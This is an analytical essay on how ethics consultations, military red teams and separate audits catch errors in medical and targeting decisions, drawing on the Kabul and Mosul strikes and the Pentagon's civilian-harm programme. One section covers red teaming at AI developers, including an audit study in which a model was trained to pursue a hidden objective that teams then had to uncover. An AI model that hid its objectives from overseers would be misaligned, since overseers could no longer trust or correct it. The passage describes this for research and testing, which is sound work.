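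A consultation can bring a decision forward without correcting it. To count corrected errors, researchers would have to know how often patients received more or less treatment than they wanted, which none of the four trials measured. Chen and colleagues noted that nobody had reported an instrument for measuring whether a consultation made a decision more ethical, so researchers tend to measure satisfaction, which is easier. But a doctor may be satisfied because the ethicist agreed with him, and a family may dislike a sound decision.

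Patients' wishes are also hard to determine. Of the 1,150 patients in Lin and colleagues' study, only 50 had an advance directive, a document stating what treatment they would accept, and 22 per cent had expressed wishes about the end of life. The trials therefore give fair evidence that ethicists can help settle disputes sooner, but almost no evidence about whether the resulting decisions were right.

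### Consultation on request and on a trigger

Most hospitals hold ethics consultations only on request, and many get few requests. Relias Media, reporting on Fox's survey, put the national total at 68,000 case consultations a year, up from 35,000 in 2000. But the growth came entirely from hospitals with 400 or more beds, and the median hospital still handled three cases a year.

Three cases a year more likely means that staff in small hospitals do not recognise serious ethical problems, or do not request a consultation, than that such problems are rare. In the Taipei trial, doctors made only three of the 16 requests that involved disagreement within the health care team. Chen and colleagues suggest that the senior doctor, who usually had the most control over the treatment, may not have known about the disagreement or may not have seen it as a problem.

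Some staff notice ethical problems but keep quiet. Relias Media reported that a department chair had told clinicians never to request an ethics consultation, and that one nurse feared for her job after reporting concerns about inadequate informed consent. These anecdotes do not show how common such pressure is.

An ethics consultation service that waits for requests mostly reviews cases in which people already disagree. If the doctors and the family agree on a treatment the patient would have refused, nobody has a reason to request a consultation. The service would miss that error however good its ethicists were, and the error would not appear in its records.

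The alternative is a rule that triggers a consultation automatically. In 1998 Dowdy and colleagues reported on a scheme in Richmond, Virginia, that brought in ethics consultants once a patient had spent more than 96 hours on a ventilator. The consultants went through a standard set of questions with the care team. These patients' records showed more communication and more decisions to forgo life-sustaining treatment than those of two other groups, one of which predated the ethics service. Patients who died also spent less time in intensive care than those who died in the other groups.

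The study had only 99 patients and did not randomise them. Rubenfeld (1998), in *Ethics Consults*, judged its design too flawed to support conclusions about the effect of the consultations. End-of-life care and hospital stays were already changing quickly, the researchers selected the groups in different ways, and they measured what staff wrote down rather than how well anyone communicated. He also observed that the consultants never met the families and acted more as mediators than as ethicists. Mediation might still help, since intensive care teams often communicate poorly.

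Andereck's trial tested a similar idea much more rigorously and found no benefit. The Cochrane reviewers suggest this may be because Schneiderman's consultants saw patients only after a nurse had identified a possible conflict, while Andereck's saw everyone who stayed five days. The reviewers classed all three trials as "proactive" consultation, but Schneiderman's trials were closer to review on request.

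If this explanation is right, using a trigger dilutes the average effect of consultation by including many patients who do not need help. Suppose one in five of the patients who died in Andereck's trial had a real dispute, and consultation shortened only those patients' stays, by three days. The average stay among all the patients who died would fall by 0.6 days, which a trial with 108 deaths could not detect. The trial therefore counts against the idea that an ethicist's early presence helps everyone, but it does not rule out a benefit for a minority.

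The hospital in Kaohsiung has a narrower trigger for consultation. Since 2013 it has required one whenever a patient, relative or clinician asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Between 2013–14 and 2018–20, average time on a ventilator among neurological patients fell from 22 days to 15, and the time from consultation to withdrawal fell from 5.0 days to 2.6. Every patient in the study had a consultation, so the study has no comparison group, and general changes in practice could have produced the same trend.

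This trigger makes sense because withdrawing treatment is usually irreversible, whereas a family can reconsider a decision to continue. It guards against stopping too soon but cannot catch treatment that goes on too long because nobody has asked to stop.

### The ethicist's employer

The hospital usually pays the ethicist, and the ethicist's advice may displease its senior doctors. The ASBH code acknowledges that employed consultants may be reluctant to disagree with someone powerful in the institution. It also gives the example of a consultant who directs an intensive care unit and feels pressure in that role to shorten a patient's stay against the patient's interests.

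Researchers have also used shorter stays to show that consultation works. *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients* summarises an analysis of the seven-hospital trial. Among patients who died, hospital costs averaged about $24,900 in the consultation group and $30,200 in the other group. An ethics service that justifies its budget with such figures has a financial reason to favour stopping treatment. No trial shows that ethicists act on this incentive, but a family arguing for more treatment could reasonably ask about it.

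Ethics services need to justify their budgets. *Ethicists May Face Cuts in FTEs, Less Protected Ethics Time* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes a hospital that cut its ethics programme, which dated from the 1990s and handled more than 400 consultations a year with two full-time ethicists.

Ethicists also depend on doctors to keep consulting them. One told Relias Media that they had considered taking a concern to the chief medical officer but worried that the doctor involved might never call again. Military lawyers face similar pressure, but they have a separate legal corps to back them, and hospital ethicists usually have no equivalent.

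The Cochrane reviewers suggest that a service provided by the hospital may lean toward satisfying staff, which might explain why relatives rated care lower in Andereck's trial. They also suggest that ethicists tend to be involved in distressing cases, but this explanation fits the trial less well because families were randomly assigned to meet the ethicist.

The profession addresses conflicts of interest mainly through its code. Under the code, consultants should avoid conflicts, disclose them, or withdraw from the cases where they arise. They should also be open about whom they report to, and should not give a "stamp of approval" to practices they believe violate agreed ethical standards. Some hospital-paid consultants tell families at the outset who employs them.

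These measures deal better with personal conflicts than with institutional ones. A consultant who withdraws because the patient is a friend can hand the case to a colleague. But if the difficulty is a powerful head of surgery, the colleague faces it too, because they have the same employer. Disclosure helps the family judge the advice but doesn't change whom the consultant reports to. Under the code, consultants are expected to negotiate terms of service that reduce such conflicts, which puts the burden on them even though they have less bargaining power than their employer. The code contains no procedure for complaints or penalties.

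The rule against stamps of approval is stronger as written, but it depends on "agreed-upon ethical standards", and people often call an ethicist because they do not agree. *Clinical Ethics and Professional Integrity* (2023) argues that the rule raises questions the profession has not yet answered. Heesters (2019) is more hopeful in *How Legal Theory Could Save the Life of Healthcare Ethics*, and argues that work on conflicts of interest can help answer critics who call hospital ethicists compromised.

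The profession also offers certification. By June 2023, 779 of the more than 27,000 ethics consultants in the United States had earned the credential, according to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*. ASBH presents it as evidence of knowledge and basic competence. Such evidence is useful because 61 per cent of hospitals in Fox's survey did not routinely assess their consultants' competence, but certification does not change who employs the ethicist.

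### Reviewing ethics cases afterwards

Few hospitals systematically evaluate their ethics services. The share of American hospitals that do so formally fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in Fox's later survey. Academic studies fill some of the gap. The Irvine researchers reviewed the charts of patients who had consultations between 2017 and 2021, and the Aachen researchers compared past consultations that ended in a recommendation with those that did not.

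Reviews like these can show who requests consultations and what the ethicists advise. But they cover only cases that led to a consultation, so they miss those that never reached the service. Kogetsu and Koimizu (2024), in *Two Approaches of ‘Proactive Consultation’*, propose a wider search for cases in Japanese hospitals, where few services receive enough requests to work well. Without waiting for a request, ethicists would join staff on ward rounds and read patients' notes, including those of past cases. In one of their scenarios, staff at first say they have nothing to raise.

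Reading past notes could give a hospital its first estimate of how many problems its ethics service misses. The reviewer would have more time than a consultant at the bedside and would not need the treating doctor's cooperation. But the review would come too late to help the patient, and the reviewer could not interview him. Staff may also have recorded little of what they said to the family, which was Rubenfeld's complaint about the Richmond study.

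A reviewer who knows that the patient died may also judge the treatment futile for that reason alone, repeating the trials' mistake. Hospitals could avoid much of this bias by giving reviewers only the notes written up to the day of the decision and by including cases in which the patient survived.

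## Does a red team inside the process reduce errors?

A red team challenges the factual claims that lawyers and ethicists mostly have to accept from the people they advise. In the warehouse example, it would ask how anyone knows the crates hold rockets, what the same video would show if they held drainpipes, and which piece of intelligence would invalidate the case if it were wrong.

Defence officials, campaigners and journalists have all named misidentification as a leading cause of civilian harm in American operations, according to *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024). An analyst who already suspects that a man is a bomber may read whatever the man does next as further proof, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The Air Force's investigator recommended red teams after a misidentification led to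 the 2021 Kabul strike.

Some red-teamers are permanent members of the cell that makes the decisions. They hear assumptions as they form and can object even to an urgent strike, but they have little time to check anything, and they get to know and like their colleagues.

Leaders can also call in a red team for a single decision. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, American officials asked analysts from outside the case to recheck whether he was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that estimates ranged from 40 per cent, given by the red team, to about 95 per cent, given by a CIA officer close to the case. Bin Laden was there, so if the president had cancelled the raid because of the lowest estimate, the red team would have caused a false alarm. However, one outcome can't show whose estimate was better reasoned.

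Other red teams test a finished system, such as a computer network or an AI model. They can attack it repeatedly, and a failure that anyone can reproduce is hard to dispute. But by then the organisation has spent the money on the system and may have announced a launch date.

### Experiments on assigned dissent

Researchers have long studied a simple version of the red team, in which one person is assigned to argue against a proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled laboratory experiments on three ways of advising a decision-maker. In the expert approach, an adviser presents a single recommendation. In devil's advocacy, someone then criticises the recommendation and its assumptions without proposing an alternative. Dialectical inquiry pairs the recommendation with a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

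Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice alone, while dialectical inquiry showed no reliable advantage over expert advice. So a critic can apparently help without having a better plan, which matters for red teams because they rarely have one.

However, criticism also strains relations within a group. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategy case. Groups that used either form of structured conflict made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. A commander or chief executive who values a harmonious staff therefore has a reason to drop the red team even if it works.

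*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared people who really held a minority view with people assigned to argue for one. The study varied what the rest of the group knew about the assigned critic's own opinion. Authentic dissenters stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the assigned critics, including those who openly agreed with their assigned position. A companion paper by the same team, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), found that listening to a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

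Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that, among managers and other employees, real disagreement within a group did more than an appointed devil's advocate to stop members from looking only for information that supported their first choice.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared it with sincere criticism. An assigned critic is probably better than no critic but worse than a colleague who has real doubts.

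Whether a red team is paid to disagree may matter less than whether its conclusion is fixed in advance. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed strikes are aimed at a misidentified target. If the red team objects to all 100, the commander learns nothing from an objection, and the chance that the target is wrong stays at 10 per cent. If it objects to six of the ten bad strikes and nine of the 90 sound ones, the chance that the target is wrong when it objects rises to 40 per cent. A red team therefore has to be free to say that it found no problem.

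Red teams can also find new evidence, which the laboratory critics mostly could not. If a red-teamer produces a recent photograph of children in the warehouse yard, her colleagues can assess it without wondering whether she is sincere. The experiments are therefore a better guide to red teams that only argue. They also involved short tasks with nobody's career at risk, so they may understate how hard it is to keep objecting to the same boss for a year.

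### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In August 2022, after press investigations of strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* to change how it prevents, investigates and responds to civilian harm. The plan consisted of 133 actions over four fiscal years and called for 166 new staff. According to ProPublica, the idea was to embed prevention specialists in targeting teams. Regional commands were to have analysts who mapped where civilians lived and what services they depended on, cells to assess reports of harm, and red teams. In the plan, the stated purpose of red teaming is to avoid mistaken target identifications.

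Under the plan, red teaming would be an independent function that ran continuously and was sometimes also a set step in targeting. The plan's proposed definition of a red team was a specially trained staff that could serve as a "devil's advocate" and examine plans from the viewpoint of adversaries and civilians. Lower levels could use improvised teams. The red team's role is close to the one that did worse in Nemeth's experiments, though the plan also gave red teams the broader job of exploring alternatives.

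Hunke and colleagues heard in interviews that the military's intelligence doctrine had adopted this definition, but the Pentagon refused to show them the text. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) quotes weaker wording from that doctrine, which describes a red team as "ad hoc" and mentions adversaries "and others" without naming civilians.

The Army closed its red-team school in 2021 to save money, then opened a new one in 2023 with $5 million and ran the first course that autumn. The commands responsible for the Middle East, Europe and Africa hired red-team staff. The Army also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which began in April 2023 with five military staff and trained 111 people in the year to September 2024, according to the center's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025). By January 2025 it had about 40 staff.

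Little public information exists about what the red teams did. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) records that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, brought red-team analysts into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen that began in 2024. Programme staff sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). General Erik Kurilla, then head of Central Command, asked for team members to take part in targeting, two people familiar with his comments told the Daily Herald. None of these accounts gives the number of strikes cancelled or changed as a result.

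The best evidence of an effect is therefore testimony. Central Command's leaders wrote in a memo that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". Their support counts for something, because they had seen the programme at work and had some reason to resent it for questioning their strikes. But they were also arguing in the memo to keep their own staff.

The Pentagon could have collected better evidence. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The Pentagon rejected its recommendation to set performance goals and measures for the plan. Hunke and colleagues also urged the Army to measure whether red-team training reduced misidentification, but the training lost its funding the following year.

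Two campaigns in Yemen allow only a loose comparison, because one was much more intense than the other. Poseidon Archer had red-team analysts in targeting. Operation Rough Rider, the more intense campaign, ran from March to May 2025, as the programme began to decline. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in Rough Rider. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 deaths, nearly as many as it had recorded from American attacks in Yemen over the previous 23 years, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

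But the pace of bombing and the political leadership had changed too. The cuts to Central Command's red team came gradually, so it is unclear how much of the team was still working that spring. Two strikes caused most of the deaths, so the total would depend mainly on whether a red team stopped those two, and might barely change even if it stopped twenty others.

### The 2025 cuts and the 2026 evaluation

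The Army asked to be relieved of the centre in President Trump's first week back in office, The Spokesman-Review reported. Soon after taking office, Hegseth polled senior commanders on three options: cut 65 per cent of the programme's staff but keep it working, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it.

Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut and none chose abolition, Defense One reported. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme. The poll offered only reductions, so it is unclear how many of the nine would have preferred no cut. Central Command, for one, wanted to keep its whole team of 16 and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if the team shrank. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, sided with the commanders, but the Army's civilian leadership called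 the programme redundant.

The cuts went well beyond what the commanders had accepted. The workforce fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to function, but it had one by the start of the war with Iran. Other accounts put its original team at about ten. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, written by a staff member of the advocacy group CIVIC, describes the loss of red teams as the loss of an internal check on confirmation bias.

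On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports about the military's investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence. One of the first things a red team would ask is how old the intelligence is, so this looks like an error the programme might have caught. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials told ProPublica the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the preceding year. They may be right, but even the full team could not have examined every target closely in a campaign of thousands of strikes, and nobody has shown that it would have examined this one.

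The Department of Defense Inspector General's evaluation of the programme, published on 13 May 2026, found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. The cuts were only part of the reason. Hiring had been slow from the start, and the steering committee did not name an office responsible for each action until December 2024, the month of its last meeting. The committee tracked progress through the commands' reports on themselves. The objective that covered misidentification and red teams was only partly complete even before the cuts. The Army then stopped paying for red-team instructors, and the Joint Staff began exploring training with a university centre in Albany, New York.

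Officials had stopped funding the work, let staff go or waited to see what would happen, but nobody had formally decided to end the programme. As of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals to close it, and Congress had not repealed the two laws that require a civilian-casualty policy and the centre. An embedded reviewer can disappear this way without anyone having to defend its removal in public.

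The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample guidance and training, for example on positively identifying targets and countering cognitive bias. The Joint Staff partly agreed but objected to the word "expedite". The inspector general also recommended that the Pentagon's policy office draw up a plan for complying with the two laws. Elbridge Colby, who heads that office, replied that the Pentagon already complied, since it had named a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the laws also require the official and the centre to carry out particular tasks. Both recommendations were unresolved when the evaluation came out, and new replies were due by 12 June.

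The evaluation concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own legally required policy. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Army Times reported that Driscoll blamed some of the disruption on reorganisation and said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm.

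By then Colby had changed his position. In April 2026 he proposed to Hegseth that the Pentagon restart the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size. Regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders from the 2025 poll supported the idea. As Defense One describes the memo, Colby justified the smaller staff by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims. These tasks all come after the fact, so a revived programme might not restore the red teams.

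The prospects for even that version are uncertain. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 appears to contain no dedicated money for the programme, according to Just Security, and the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about a revival in August 2026. A defence official told The Intercept that the remaining staff had been "boxed out" when they tried to examine strikes from Rough Rider. In September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO-hosted meeting of a civilian-protection group it had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

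### Red teaming at AI developers

AI developers use the term "red team" for testers who try to make a model behave harmfully or investigate whether it could help someone do harm. Some are employees and others are outside specialists under contract. They also question assumptions, chiefly that the safeguards work, but they can test the system itself, which isn't possible with an airstrike.

Testing often starts before a model is finished. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o (the safety document published with the model) describes more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. From early March to late June 2024, they tested successive versions with different levels of protection. OpenAI released the model's text features in May, while testing was still under way, and held back its new voice features.

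The version of a model that testers receive determines what they can learn. They can use an early version without safeguards to find out what the model is capable of, and a late one to find out whether the safeguards hold. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) discuss this choice in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving British and American government testers both unprotected and fully protected versions of its models, along with internal documents and live readings from its safety filters. It reported that deeper access helped them find more serious weaknesses, and that one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. Many testers get much less access, sometimes little more than a customer would.

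Executives usually decide whether a finding delays a release, following their company's formal release procedures, and testers seldom have the power to delay it themselves. The GPT-4o testers found that the voice system occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In June 2024 OpenAI postponed the voice feature by a month, in part because it said the model needed to improve at detecting and refusing certain content. The testing may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI also cited the user experience and its computing infrastructure.

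Practitioners' best argument for red teaming is that it finds problems nobody had thought to measure. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on Microsoft's internal work to distinguish red teaming from benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions and so can't reveal kinds of harm those questions don't cover. They also recommend testing the whole product, since a weakness may lie in the software around the model. Automated tools let their team cover more ground, but the team still wanted people to judge harms that depend on culture, expertise or emotion. They also argue that securing an AI system is never complete.

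If testing can always find more problems, a reader of a safety document can't tell from "we red-teamed the model" whether the work took four months or an afternoon. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* and found wide differences in what teams tested, who took part, what resources they had and what happened to the results. They concluded that red teaming is useful, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre.

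Time pressure makes the charge more plausible. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, whereas GPT-4's testers had months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That could well be true for faults the company already knew how to look for, but it is less convincing for unfamiliar ones, which are the main reason to hire a red team.

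Developers can measure some of what their testers miss by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could inspect the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to establish a miss rate, but other developers could repeat the exercise. A military command could similarly plant known misidentifications in a targeting exercise and count how many its red team caught.

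## What do separate audits find, and do they deter?

Planted errors can show how well a red team performs in an exercise. Learning how many real decisions went wrong requires a later review by someone with time, full records and no stake in the answer, which is what a separate audit is meant to provide. An audit may also prevent errors if people take more care when they expect one.

### How an audit works

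Suppose the warehouse strike went ahead, and the neighbours say it killed a family. Someone auditing the strike could ask only the questions that the audit's mandate allows, and a narrow mandate can exclude the most important one. For example, the Pentagon inspector general's evaluation of the boat strikes does not cover whether they were legal.

An auditor who examines only strikes that drew complaints will miss those whose survivors had no way to complain, and she can't estimate how often strikes go wrong. A random sample of all strikes would solve both problems. Even a warning from inside the military may not be enough to get a case examined. *Towards Accountability* (Ramming Chappell, 2024) discusses a strike in Syria where an Air Force lawyer's warning led to no investigation.

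Next, she needs the intelligence file, the video, the message logs and access to the people who were in the room. The records leave out what the people who made them missed, so she also needs evidence from outside the organisation, such as the site, witnesses and hospital records.

An auditor compares what happened with a standard. The US government's auditing manual, the Yellow Book, breaks a finding into four elements: what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what effect it had. The choice of standard can determine the result in advance. The law of war judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a strike on a family may be lawful if the commander reasonably believed the building held rockets. The same strike fails if the standard is whether the building actually held rockets.

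The people under audit normally see a draft and reply to it, which helps catch the auditor's mistakes but also lets them bargain over wording. Someone then has to check whether anything changed, because auditors can usually only recommend. An organisation can accept a recommendation and then underfund it, as the Pentagon did with its civilian-harm programme.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

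On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at an airport gate. Over the next three days, commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to the group. Drones followed the car for eight hours. At 4.53 pm, a missile hit it in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport.

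The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) published their names and ages, and lists the youngest as two.

About six hours later the military acknowledged that civilians might have died. But officials said they were confident they had stopped an imminent attack, and cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. On 1 September General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, called it a "righteous strike".

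Reporters refuted this account. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes how the New York Times used security-camera footage to reconstruct Ahmadi's day almost minute by minute. The containers that analysts had taken for explosives held water, which he was bringing home because his water supply was erratic. A bag he received that had seemed suspicious was a laptop bag from his boss. Explosives experts told the Times and the Washington Post that the missile had caused the only significant blast.

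On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, withdrew the official account and called the strike a mistake. He said at a briefing that the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wondered whether the Pentagon would have admitted the mistake "even in the absence of press reports" (Roll Call, 2021). McKenzie had opened his investigation within a day of the strike, so the military might have reached the same conclusion without the press. But its leaders were still defending the strike several days into that investigation.

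Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, for a second review. Said had no connection to operations in Afghanistan. He took sworn testimony from 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*. On 3 November he announced that he had found no violation of law and no negligence. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

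Said's most striking finding was that the strike team's own video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he told reporters, according to CBS News. Just Security wrote that he later told the Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch, but maintained that viewers could easily have missed the children. CIA analysts apparently did see signs of children, but they were not with the strike team, and the information arrived too late.

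Said recommended that strike teams guard against confirmation bias, for example by including a red team, and that they share information better. Said also recommended that the military review how it checks for civilians before a strike.

### Did the military clear itself?

Said's report is classified. According to The Intercept (2021), the public got a press conference and a one-page summary, neither of which included the specific intelligence behind the strike. CIVIC called on the Pentagon to publish the investigation, noting that it had done so after the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz and a 2017 strike in Mosul.

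Said was independent of the strike team but not of the armed forces. He answered to the civilian leadership that had defended the strike, and he left punishment to the chain of command, calling it "commander business", the Associated Press reported. Austin asked McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command for advice, and in December 2021 he accepted their view that nobody should be disciplined. McKenzie had publicly taken full responsibility for the strike, so he was advising on whether to discipline anyone for a failure in his own command.

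Rosenblatt (2026), in *Ice in Minneapolis, the “Blue Wall of Silence,” and Investigative Cover-Ups*, argues from three American military cases that self-investigation has served to exonerate suspects. The Kabul case fits that description only in part. Said had good access, and he found the child on the video and made it public, which someone attempting a cover-up is unlikely to have done. His review was weaker in the standard he applied and in how far he carried his conclusions.

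The finding of "no violation" may well be correct, since an honest mistake can be lawful, but it doesn't settle whether the methods were sound. Said confined his recommendations to urgent self-defence strikes and warned against drawing wider lessons from a "very unique" case. Just Security's writer found this hard to accept. Analysts had misread a common car, a laptop bag and some water, using techniques the military had refined over twenty years. A journalist at the press conference told Said that his proposals felt like "tweaks around the edges". Just Security suggested that the government might need an independent oversight board outside the military.

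### What larger samples show

The Kabul strike offered in several ways the best conditions for after-the-fact review, because it happened in a capital city full of reporters and the defence secretary ordered the inquiry himself. Most strikes get much less attention.

For CIVIC's *In Search of Answers*, researchers from CIVIC and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute analysed 228 American military investigations of reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent of the cases and visited the site in 16 per cent. According to the research team's summary in Just Security, *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, investigators rarely explained why they had done neither, and commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

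Investigators sometimes had good reasons not to visit a site, which may be under enemy control, and some brought witnesses elsewhere or asked local people for photographs instead. But investigators who stay away can miss a great deal. After the 2017 Mosul strike, it took a team on the ground to establish that dozens of civilians had been sheltering in the building. An unpublished Defense Department study, cited in The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020), compared first assessments from the air in Afghanistan with later investigations by ground forces. In 90 per cent of the cases analysed, the first assessment had missed civilian casualties that the ground forces later found. This figure depends on how the researchers chose their cases, so it isn't an error rate for all strikes, but it shows that an assessment from the air can't reliably rule out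 civilian casualties.

The New York Times obtained a larger set of files through information requests and lawsuits. Azmat Khan's articles about them, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, cover 1,311 of at least 2,866 "credibility assessments" of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Officers assessed whether each strike had more likely than not harmed civilians, and judged 216 of the reports credible. They visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

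The two studies examined different stages, so their figures for site visits, 16 per cent and almost none, do not show a collapse. Credibility assessments are a first filter, while the CIVIC and Columbia team studied investigations, which go further. But the filter matters a great deal, because a report that fails it is normally not pursued. Even in credible cases, officers recommended a full investigation less than 12 per cent of the time.

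Khan checked the military's work by visiting the sites herself. The Times went to the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. One of the rejected reports concerned a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul in January 2017. The officers had dismissed it after reviewing 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage that showed no dead civilians. Sixteen civilians had died, which the Pentagon acknowledged in September 2020 after years of follow-up by the Times.

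The military also made errors in cases it accepted. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. Military investigators estimated that between seven and 24 civilians might have died, found no negligence and called for no further action. Khan documented more than 120 deaths. Where the military had relied on earlier ground investigations by journalists or charities, its death tolls roughly matched outside reporting. In the other accepted cases she checked, the true toll was nearly double the official one.

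The military's files also contained errors about causes. They listed misidentification as playing a part in 4 per cent of the accepted cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole campaign. Still, an analyst who has mistaken a farmer for a fighter will probably record him as a dead fighter, and a reviewer who relies on that analyst's notes will repeat the mistake.

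In many cases the unit that carried out a strike also assessed it, so these after-the-fact reviews were not separate audits. Some were cursory. One special operations unit took a single paragraph to reject a report of up to nine deaths, saying it had reviewed its strikes in the area and found no evidence. More than half of the rejections happened because officers could not match the report to a strike in the logs, or found too many possible matches. Khan found that the logs were often incomplete or inaccurate.

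Reviewers can also disregard clear evidence they have read. Before a strike on a suspected chemical-weapons site in Mosul in March 2016, a representative of the US Agency for International Development warned that children seen playing nearby probably lived there. Military officials overruled her, and the strike killed a family of 21 at dinner. The later assessment recorded her warning but stated that the intelligence had revealed no pattern of civilian life and that the strike "fully complied" with the law of war. The reviewers still recommended a full investigation of how the intelligence had gone wrong.

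### Israel's adviser and prosecutor

In Israel, the Military Advocate General heads the corps that advises commanders on the law, including the law of targeting, and also decides whether to open criminal investigations and prosecute soldiers. If a commander followed bad legal advice, a proper investigation would have to examine the advocate general's own office. A United Nations committee of experts chaired by the German lawyer Christian Tomuschat raised this conflict of interest in 2010, after the Gaza war of 2008–09.

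The same year, Israel's government set up a commission under Jacob Turkel, a retired Supreme Court judge, after Israeli commandos killed activists aboard a flotilla bound for Gaza. In its second report, in 2013, the commission concluded that the investigation system broadly met international standards, and it recommended 18 improvements. It accepted that one officer could hold both roles but wanted stronger safeguards, including closer supervision by the civilian attorney general and a stronger position for the chief military prosecutor.

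The commission also objected to using operational debriefings to make decisions about criminal investigations. Soldiers are supposed to speak freely in debriefings so that the army can learn, which makes debriefings a poor way to collect evidence against them. In 2014 the military created a separate fact-finding body of officers from outside the chain of command under review. It passes its findings to the advocate general, who still decides what happens next.

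The recent record is poor, though hard to measure. Action on Armed Violence, a research charity in London, counted 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli military said it was investigating, or would investigate, alleged abuses or civilian harm by its forces. One case led to a prison sentence. Investigators found errors or violations in five others and closed seven without finding fault. The remaining 39 were still under review or had no reported outcome. The charity's headline figure of 88 per cent combines these 39 with the seven closed without a finding of fault, although an unresolved case hasn't been shown to end that way. The sample came from English-language news coverage, so it contains mostly prominent incidents, which I would expect investigators to pursue hardest.

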